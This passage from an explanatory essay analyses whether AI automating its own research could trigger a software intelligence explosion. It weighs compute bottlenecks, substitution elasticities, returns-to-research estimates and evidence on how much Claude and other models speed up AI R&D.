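A better test would have several equally skilled teams, of people or AI systems, improve algorithmic efficiency under different limits on the size of a training run, such as 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² operations. Each team would get the same number of runs and earn credit only for improvements within its own limit. If the past pattern came from researchers' incentives, the team with the lowest limit should progress about as fast as the others, using different methods. If there is less to discover with small training runs, that team should fall behind. Trying each team's methods at the other limits would show which ones depend on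 scale.

The low limits take little computing to test. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, one chip could complete a run of 10¹⁸ operations in about 40 minutes. But results there would be only indirect evidence about the frontier, where far fewer people have had a chance to look for improvements. If each team got a thousand runs at a limit of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the size of the 17-day run in the earlier example, each team would keep 10,000 chips busy for more than 47 years.

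## Whether extra thinking can replace experiments on computers

AI companies spend far more on trying out ideas than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 percent went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research, and unreleased models.

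The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2, that comes to about $400 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before selling shares. Final runs took 22.6 percent of the research compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

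These are shares of money, not of arithmetic operations, and chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Some of the remainder went to things other than experiments, so experiments accounted for at most 90 percent of the spending. That is still a lot of money. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026.

Followers can skip some of these experiments because the leader has already run them, which may be why MiniMax spent more of its budget on final runs. Z.ai's share, though, was hardly higher than OpenAI's. A software intelligence explosion would also need to replace experiments that nobody has run. As algorithms improved, the same chips could do more and more thinking, but the compute available for experiments would stay the same. How much research sped up would depend on how well thinking can replace experimental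 compute.

### A formula for thinking and compute

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [α K^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems do. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to thinking. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and below zero they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

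To find the limit, keep K at 1 and let L grow forever. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, because it is 1 divided by an ever larger number. Only the compute term remains, and Y approaches

α^(1/ρ).

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 is 0.5^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32, so research could go at most 32 times as fast as today. At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 6. At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches zero it becomes K^α L^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

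| Increase in thinking, with compute fixed | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million-fold | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

A ceiling on the pace of research doesn't limit how much software can improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year at today's pace, a year at six times that pace multiplies it by 3⁶ = 729. But research probably couldn't stay that fast, because ideas get harder to find. Near the ceiling, extra thinking barely speeds up research, so it can't make up for the growing difficulty.

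The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute. At today's levels, α is the elasticity of progress with respect to compute, and it should equal compute's share of research spending in a company that divides its budget sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that makes α two thirds rather than a half, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to about 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

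### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that limited compute would stop a software intelligence explosion. The essay accepts that an explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers, but argues that research also needs data from experiments. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research at the time, and the essay uses other industries to gauge roughly how much experimental data research needs.

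Its main example is a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, σ, is 0.7. This means that if wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of machines, producers use 0.7 percent more machinery per worker. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), a σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 5. Epoch AI concludes that any explosion would "fizzle out" before software had become ten times as efficient. The essay doesn't give the calculation, and the ceiling alone doesn't imply this conclusion. At a rate of threefold a year, five years' worth of progress in one year would raise efficiency 243-fold.

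Epoch AI adds that, of the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments help. But a field that attracts a lot of money will usually gain researchers and chips together, and Epoch AI admits that it can't tell from this pattern whether one could replace the other. It also notes that software libraries and coding tools had already automated much of researchers' programming without any explosion, though that is weak evidence about AI that could do the whole job. Epoch AI describes the essay's evidence as low in quality and doesn't rule out an explosion.

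### More researchers or better ones?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the software explosion scenario discussed earlier, answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers estimates from manufacturing a poor guide to AI research and thinks the true ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

One of his reasons is that those estimates measure the effect of giving a factory more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. These are only guesses from a small group, but they support the common view that ability matters a great deal in research.

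Greater ability raises the ceiling only if it gets more out of each experiment. If one brilliant researcher simply does the work of 20 ordinary ones, L is larger but the ceiling stays the same. Suppose instead that one experiment in fifty normally leads to an improvement. A researcher who chooses experiments so well that one in five does will get ten times as many improvements from the same chips, as if K had risen tenfold.

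AI may already be able to do some of this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which ideas would succeed. But in the example, choosing experiments well can multiply the results by at most fifty, because at that point every experiment succeeds.

Critics of Davidson's essay also objected that good judgment about experiments comes largely from seeing the results of earlier ones, and goes out of date as methods change. He replied that copies of an AI can share what they learn. If an advance takes a thousand experiments, a human expert might see the details of ten, while every copy could learn from all of them. This would make better use of the experiments but wouldn't remove the need to run them.

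### Cheaper experiments

Davidson also repeats the point he made earlier with Eth, that better algorithms make experiments need less computing power. This is central to the disagreement because it means the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't.

An experiment one percent as large as the 17-day training run in the earlier example takes the same chips about four hours, so the laboratory could run 100 of them in 17 days. If algorithmic efficiency then doubles, the laboratory can run 200 in the same time with equally capable models. If the AI researchers also need only half as much compute to think, the amount of thinking doubles. When both inputs double, the pace given by the formula doubles at any value of ρ. Thinking and experiments could then be strict complements without putting a ceiling on the pace.

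A sceptic can answer that experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. If the laboratory uses its better method to train a more capable model in the same 17 days, and only experiments at one percent of that run's size are informative, it can again run only 100 experiments. This objection is serious because some of the most valuable past inventions helped mainly in large training runs.

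One of Forethought's two replies is that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that are a smaller and smaller fraction of the final run. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and cite the OpenAI and DeepMind studies behind the two rules for dividing compute between network size and training text. But OpenAI's rule turned out to be wrong, so extrapolation can also lead to expensive mistakes.

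The other reply is that algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. The number fell because final training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Davidson argues that progress should have slowed if such experiments were essential.

One critic pointed out that the world's total may be the wrong quantity. A company that multiplies its budget for a final model by a hundred can do the same with its budget for experiments, and keep running 500 experiments at a thousandth of the final size. Davidson suspected that companies had expanded their final runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't sure. In 2024 OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other work for every dollar it spent on final runs, but no comparable figures exist for earlier years, so there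 is too little data to tell whether he was right.

A company could also avoid the problem for a while by not trying to train a more capable model. It would use each gain in efficiency to make equally capable models with less compute, and its experiments could shrink too. This would give it a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, but they wouldn't get any smarter.

### Far outside the data

Estimates of ρ usually come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. In an intelligence explosion, the ratio of thinking to compute would change by factors of thousands or millions. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic, and the table above shows why. When thinking doubles, the three values of ρ give almost the same pace, between 1.38 and 1.41. When it increases a millionfold, one gives 5.6 and another 1,000. There is therefore good reason to distrust the ceiling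 of 5 or 6, though the true ceiling could be lower as well as higher.

He argues for a higher ceiling by noting that studies covering longer periods tend to find values of ρ nearer to zero. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because producers eventually invent methods that suit whichever input is plentiful. This usually takes years, but millions of fast AI researchers might reorganize their own work in days or weeks. The comparison is imperfect because producers who adapt over decades can also replace their equipment to suit the new methods, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't.

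Davidson adds that thinking could in principle replace compute completely, because enough AI systems could work through an experiment's calculations in their reasoning. He doesn't propose this as a practical method, and on fixed hardware it would be self-defeating, because the AI systems would be running on chips that could have run the experiment directly.

Companies already devote some chip time to thinking. Cunningham and colleagues say OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought the extra thinking was worth the chip time. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that running AI researchers still costs little compared with salaries and experiments, so the growth shows little about how useful thinking would be once it was abundant.

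The history of AI research provides another test of the formula. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100 million-fold in the 13 years to 2025, while the human effort in frontier research grew a few thousandfold. On those figures, compute per unit of effort grew about 30,000-fold. If ρ were −0.4 and compute and human effort had begun with equal shares of spending, compute's share should now be less than 2 percent, because researchers would have far more compute than they could use. Companies instead spend heavily on compute and want more.

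Davidson accepted this as strong evidence against a low ρ in the simple version of the formula. He thought it was weaker evidence if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, since that number has not grown enormously. So this argument, too, depends on whether experiments must grow with the frontier.

Chan and colleagues suggest judging the effect of far more thinking by considering the reverse case. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if the researchers thought a tenth as fast. That doesn't imply that far more thinking would speed progress up dramatically, because the formula predicts such a slowdown even when the ceiling is low. At ρ = −0.4, losing nine tenths of the researchers cuts the pace to about a quarter, while an unlimited supply raises it less than sixfold.

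### Several routes to better software

The formula treats AI research as a single activity, all held back by a shortage of compute. Davidson thinks there are several ways to improve AI, and that progress needs only one that works without large experiments. Researchers might rely on small runs, design far better experiments, write better scaffolding, or improve the data by using the model and learning from the results. They would turn to whichever method made the best use of abundant thinking.

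Such routes exist, since techniques applied after the main training run have sometimes improved models as much as a large increase in training compute would. But Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which progress on the easy parts could stall. First, Amdahl's law applies again, so if AI can improve only one of two equally costly parts of training, the total cost can at most halve. Second, some improvements, such as making fuller use of a chip's capacity, can yield only limited gains. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost.

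Davidson's last argument is that the speed limits inferred from manufacturing are too low to believe. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress even ten times as fast. They could optimize every program, stop unpromising experiments early and look for entirely new approaches, while a washing machine factory has no comparable way to use extra thinking. This is an intuition, though he formed it partly by talking to AI researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

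He also considers the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 fairly unimportant until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it matters sooner. With a thousandfold growth in thinking, research would already go 10 times as fast if ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ = 0, so a decade's research would take a year in the first case and about four months in the second.

Overall, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Whether a ceiling would prevent this depends on how fast software improves now. If it improves threefold a year, a 100,000-fold gain would take about ten and a half years at today's pace. Research would then have to average more than ten times that pace, which is impossible if the ceiling is six times. If software improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimated, the same gain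 would take only five years at today's pace, and a ceiling just below six times would barely allow it.

### What AI companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the borrowed figures with an estimate from AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mixture of staff and research compute for the research it wanted to do. That implies

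ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The more strongly companies shift toward compute as it becomes cheaper relative to wages, the higher σ is. Above 1, compute and thinking are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements.

In this compute model, σ was 2.58. At that value, compute and thinking would substitute for each other so well that extra thinking could speed up research without limit.

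Whitfill and Wu also estimated a frontier-experiment model, in which researchers need experiments that keep up with the largest training runs. It replaces K in the production formula with

E = x × (research compute / training compute).

x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If experiments a thousandth as large as the final run are good enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise E, because they increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same factor. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, thinking and experiments would be perfect complements and the ceiling would be 1, so even unlimited thinking wouldn't speed up research.

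The opposite answers come from mostly the same facts. Between 2014 and 2024, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. Each arithmetic operation became much cheaper over that period, and buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as its price falls are using it to replace other things. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on compute even as its price rose, which suggests they probably find it hard to replace.

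If the compute model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. This is a technical reason to doubt the model, though the compute model has somewhat better data.

None of the data are very good. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the frontier-experiment model, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Both estimates would be biased if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if the assumed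 ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout.

In their theory, if compute and thinking are complements, an explosion requires algorithms to become so much easier to improve as they get better that even a constant number of human researchers could produce one. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. But the condition assumes that better algorithms increase the amount of thinking and not the number of useful experiments, an assumption Davidson rejects. Their analysis also treats all researchers as equally able, so it can't test his argument about smarter ones.

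Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings "inconclusive" in their September 2026 review, because the data are poor and nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute. Chan and colleagues agree that the second question is the crucial unknown. They think the limited evidence suggests that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they also think that better extrapolation from small runs is plausible.

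### Experiments on research itself

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers could learn little more from statistics about past research and should run experiments instead. They proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group improved its algorithms. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most chips to the teams and ideas they already consider promising, so if those teams make more progress, the chips may not be the reason. Ho and Whitfill also wanted to test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data.

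Researchers have begun to study the question about data, for example in the experiment described earlier, which compared training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 on small models. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomized budgets among the data they would like AI companies to produce, so apparently nobody had published an experiment with them by then.

The main obstacle is cost. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to vary both the number of researchers and the amount of compute for experiments, and they suggest using AI researchers in place of people to save money. A company could even more cheaply ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

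But doubling the amount of thinking is probably too small a change to answer the question. With equal weights, it makes research 1.41 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 1.38 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, and no manager could tell the difference. The answers could help rule out the extreme case in which extra thinking is useless, but they couldn't show whether the speedup has a ceiling of 6 (ρ = −0.4) or no ceiling (ρ = 0). With a hundred times the thinking, the predicted speedups are 10 at ρ = 0 and 3.9 at ρ = −0.4, a difference that a well-run experiment might detect. A company couldn't easily hire a hundred times as many people for one of two otherwise identical projects, but it could give one project 10 copies of an AI researcher and the other 1,000, and set aside the same number of chips for experiments in each.

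## Whether self-improving software speeds up or slows down

Even if extra thinking speeds up AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress could slow later as improvements get harder to find. Economists use a standard equation to work out whether better AI researchers can make up for that.

### The growth equation

Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a description of technology in general, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour, then

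dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which A increases. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

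Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β.

If a fixed number of people do the research, the top of this fraction stays constant while the bottom grows, so progress slows. To keep growth steady, the company has to hire fast enough that L^λ grows as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of the workforce. This ratio is the returns to research, or r, and economists can estimate it from history. If efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r was 1.5.

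Now let AI systems do all the research. If a doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them on the same chips, L is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one come faster, even with no new chips or people. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

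For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes three months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long at r = 1.2 and 1.15 times as long at r = 0.8.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 3 months | 2.6 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 3 months | 1.7 months |
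| Tenth | 10.4 months | 3 months | 0.9 months |
| First ten together | 61 months | 30 months | 17 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | Never | 23 months |

The last entry, 3 / (1 − 0.87), is the sum of an infinite series whose terms shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. Solomonoff's equations reached infinity in a similar way, but through cheaper hardware.

Software could change "arbitrarily fast" in the sense that, at r = 1.2, efficiency's doubling time would fall below any given length before the 23 months are over. But the first doubling to take less than a day would be the 34th, and by then efficiency would have risen almost nine billion-fold. If AI software can't improve that much, it will never change that fast, even with r above 1.

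### How quickly the doublings shrink

An r of 1.2 can also mean a very slow acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses the same kind of equation with a β of 0.25. They start with a λ of 0.6 but halve it to 0.3, because they assume that research depends half on thinking and half on experiment compute, which stays fixed. Since 0.3 / 0.25 is 1.2, r is the same as before, but here each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes three months, infinitely many take more than seven years.

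The equation also ignores the delay before each improvement goes into a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay and defines a "reproduction number" for AI, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow with each generation of models, and if it is below 1, they die away.

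Those effects can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however productive the research becomes. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, they can grow about fivefold in a year. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle.

It can do that by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden tested this in a version of their model where training time must halve whenever the pace of research doubles. If doubling the pace previously took five doublings of software efficiency, it now takes six, because one is used to halve the training time. Their forecasts hardly changed. The need to retrain models therefore seems to be a weaker objection than the shortage of compute for experiments, at least until training runs become so short that other delays matter more.

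Burtsev also considers several companies that learn from one another. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson of Forethought explain r with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing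 by half each time, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

Eth and Davidson take their real-world values mainly from Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common planning and scheduling method), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how much game-playing AI learns from each piece of data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT. Eth and Davidson add a very rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general.

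They consider image recognition the best evidence, but its 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes a slowdown. Counting researchers also ignores their average ability, which may have changed as the field grew. And Epoch AI measured the cost of training a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model. The figure of 4 is weaker still, because it divides a typical yearly improvement of 28 percent by the 7 percent growth of programming jobs and computing degrees in the United States, and very few programmers invent better algorithms.

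These estimates also leave out improvements after the main training run and most gains in what models can do. Eth and Davidson think including them would raise r to between 1 and 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more and more compute. This range allows both an explosion and a slowdown.

Software could improve quickly at first even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. They say this is roughly equal to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

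Davidson and Houlden narrowed the range to a central estimate of 1.2 by adjusting the figure for image recognition step by step.

| Step in the estimate | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the greater ability of models that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that no longer grows | 3 |
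| Allow for the lack of ever larger computers to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements that people will have made by 2030 | 1.2 |

The second step doubles r based on small experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other adjustments give a final value of about 0.6. The fifth step is also doubtful because it again relies on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 9 months by one measure but every 16 months at a fixed level of performance. Language models may depend more on scale. If the step used the rates that Cunningham and colleagues quote for language models, 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale, the final value would be about 0.9.

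Ryan Greenblatt based his calculation on language models from the start. He assumed that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year while compute grows fourfold and useful labour 1.6-fold, and that labour accounts for 60 percent of research. After correction of a mistake that a reader found, the calculation gives an r of 0.9. But that counts a doubling of training efficiency as only one doubling of AI labour. If it counts as two doublings, as Davidson and Houlden also assume, r becomes 1.8.

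Both calculations depend heavily on how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. To reflect this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that it exceeds 1.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid counting AI researchers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and ask whether the following product exceeds 1:

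returns to research × extra research per index point × index points per gain in efficiency.

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. The last number is about 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points and a doubling adds about 4.5. The middle number, the extra research that one point makes possible, must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

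Raising the index by one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. To keep progress going at the same rate, the more capable model must then make research 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

The measured gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

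Their conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. They used threefold a year, from a study of the main training run alone, but they also list Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold for all stages of training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports a similar figure, because it quotes an informal estimate by Anthropic that later improvements add another threefold a year, which would make ninefold in total. With tenfold progress and everything else unchanged, the returns to research rise from 1 to

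ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1,

and the threshold falls to 1 / (2.1 × 6.5), or about 7 percent. The observed 9 percent is then enough, and the verdict is reversed.

However, the tenfold estimate is for early 2026, and research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold too, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold again. The dependence on scale also raises the threshold, to above 40 percent if software on fixed hardware improves only 1.5-fold a year and research effort still triples.

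The 9 percent is also uncertain. The calculation combines figures for two different models, since the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, above either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since newer models can take over more of the work.

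### How much AI contributes to AI research

The reversed verdict also depends on the fourfold figure being roughly right. To meet the threshold of 7 percent a point over 16 points, research must become a little over three times as productive. If Claude has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4 percent a point, and tenfold software progress isn't enough either.

There are good reasons to think fourfold is too high. It is the staff's own estimate, and gentic.news reports a similar median from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. METR's survey of technical workers gave a range of 1.4-fold to twofold. People are also poor judges of such gains. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, coarse questions and presentation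 of the results. The podcast notes for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* list a post in which Greenblatt says a real fourfold gain would radically shorten his forecasts.

Anthropic gave a lower figure for its research as a whole. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. This figure suits the calculation better than a survey about individual output, because research also includes experiments that Claude can't speed up. It suggests that the loop was still too weak in the summer of 2026, even if software was improving tenfold a year.

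The share of the work that AI does is rising quickly, though. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, as Campbell reported, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it. Even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if people did the rest at their old pace. Claude helps with much of the remaining work too, so the actual speedup could be higher.

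OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that runs coding models internally is also less conclusive than it sounds. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started below 1 percent, and it can't rise 100-fold again. The share measures what the company puts into research, not the progress that results. If progress didn't speed up as much, the returns to research would have fallen.

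AI models have had mixed results on tests of research skill. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This matters because choosing what to try next is much of a researcher's job, and it is the skill most likely to save compute on experiments. But humans are most likely to choose poorly at difficult moments, so Claude's advantage may be smaller in ordinary work. AI models also beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often failed at complicated debugging.

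METR tested more directly whether extra AI labour keeps producing improvements. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews that human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but after spending a few thousand dollars they had almost stopped finding new ones. As Cunningham and colleagues note, this suggests that the feedback from running more AI labour is currently weak. The result comes from a single run, and it is weaker evidence about a real explosion, where each new generation of models would be more capable. But it suggests that an explosion would need better AI researchers, not just more copies of the current ones.

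The Next Web reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. This is a real acceleration, but developers were also adding chips, people and data. Burtsev points out that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A company can speed up by spending more while the loop is weak, and a loop that has only just become self-sustaining may at first look like ordinary progress.

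Anthropic does not think it has reached full self-improvement, meaning an AI that designs and develops its own successor without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this possible but not inevitable. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at the company, so for now people's ability to check the work limits how much AI can do. If AI takes over the reviewing too, the gain per index point could jump, and a calculation based on 2025 and 2026 may not stay valid for long.

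### How much better AI software could get

Even if r starts above 1, it has to fall to zero by the time software is as good as it can be. An explosion therefore needs plenty of room for software to improve, as well as strong feedback. Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a reference point to estimate how much room will remain once AI can do all AI research.

They assume that the first such AI will take 10²⁸ operations to train. A common estimate for everything a human brain computes while growing up and learning a profession is 10²⁴ operations. If the two are equally capable, the human learns 10,000 times as efficiently as the AI. Both numbers are uncertain, so the factor could be anywhere from a hundred to a million. They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible.

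| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more experience than fits into one life | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Time spent only on relevant subjects | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
| A combination of the best traits found in different people | 3 to 10-fold |
| A better learning method than evolution found | 3 to 30-fold |
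| Direct exchange of thoughts between copies | 3 to 10-fold |

Multiplying these gains gives a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. If the gap between AI and people is included, software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient.

They admit that much of this is guesswork. The largest entry applies the Chinchilla recipe, which balances the size of a network against the amount of its training text, to the brain. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one a second, so by that recipe it has far too little experience for its size. Nobody knows whether the recipe applies to brains as it does to language models. The figure of 10²⁴ also leaves out evolution, which prepared the brain for learning before birth, so human learning may be less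 efficient than it looks.

Gains so far have been much smaller. Even the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for GPT-2's level of performance is over a thousand times smaller than the bottom of the range. That doesn't refute the range, since people have worked on large language models for less than a decade. Human learning is also good evidence that there is some room for improvement, because the brain is a working example. But a method that suits the brain may run badly on an Nvidia chip.

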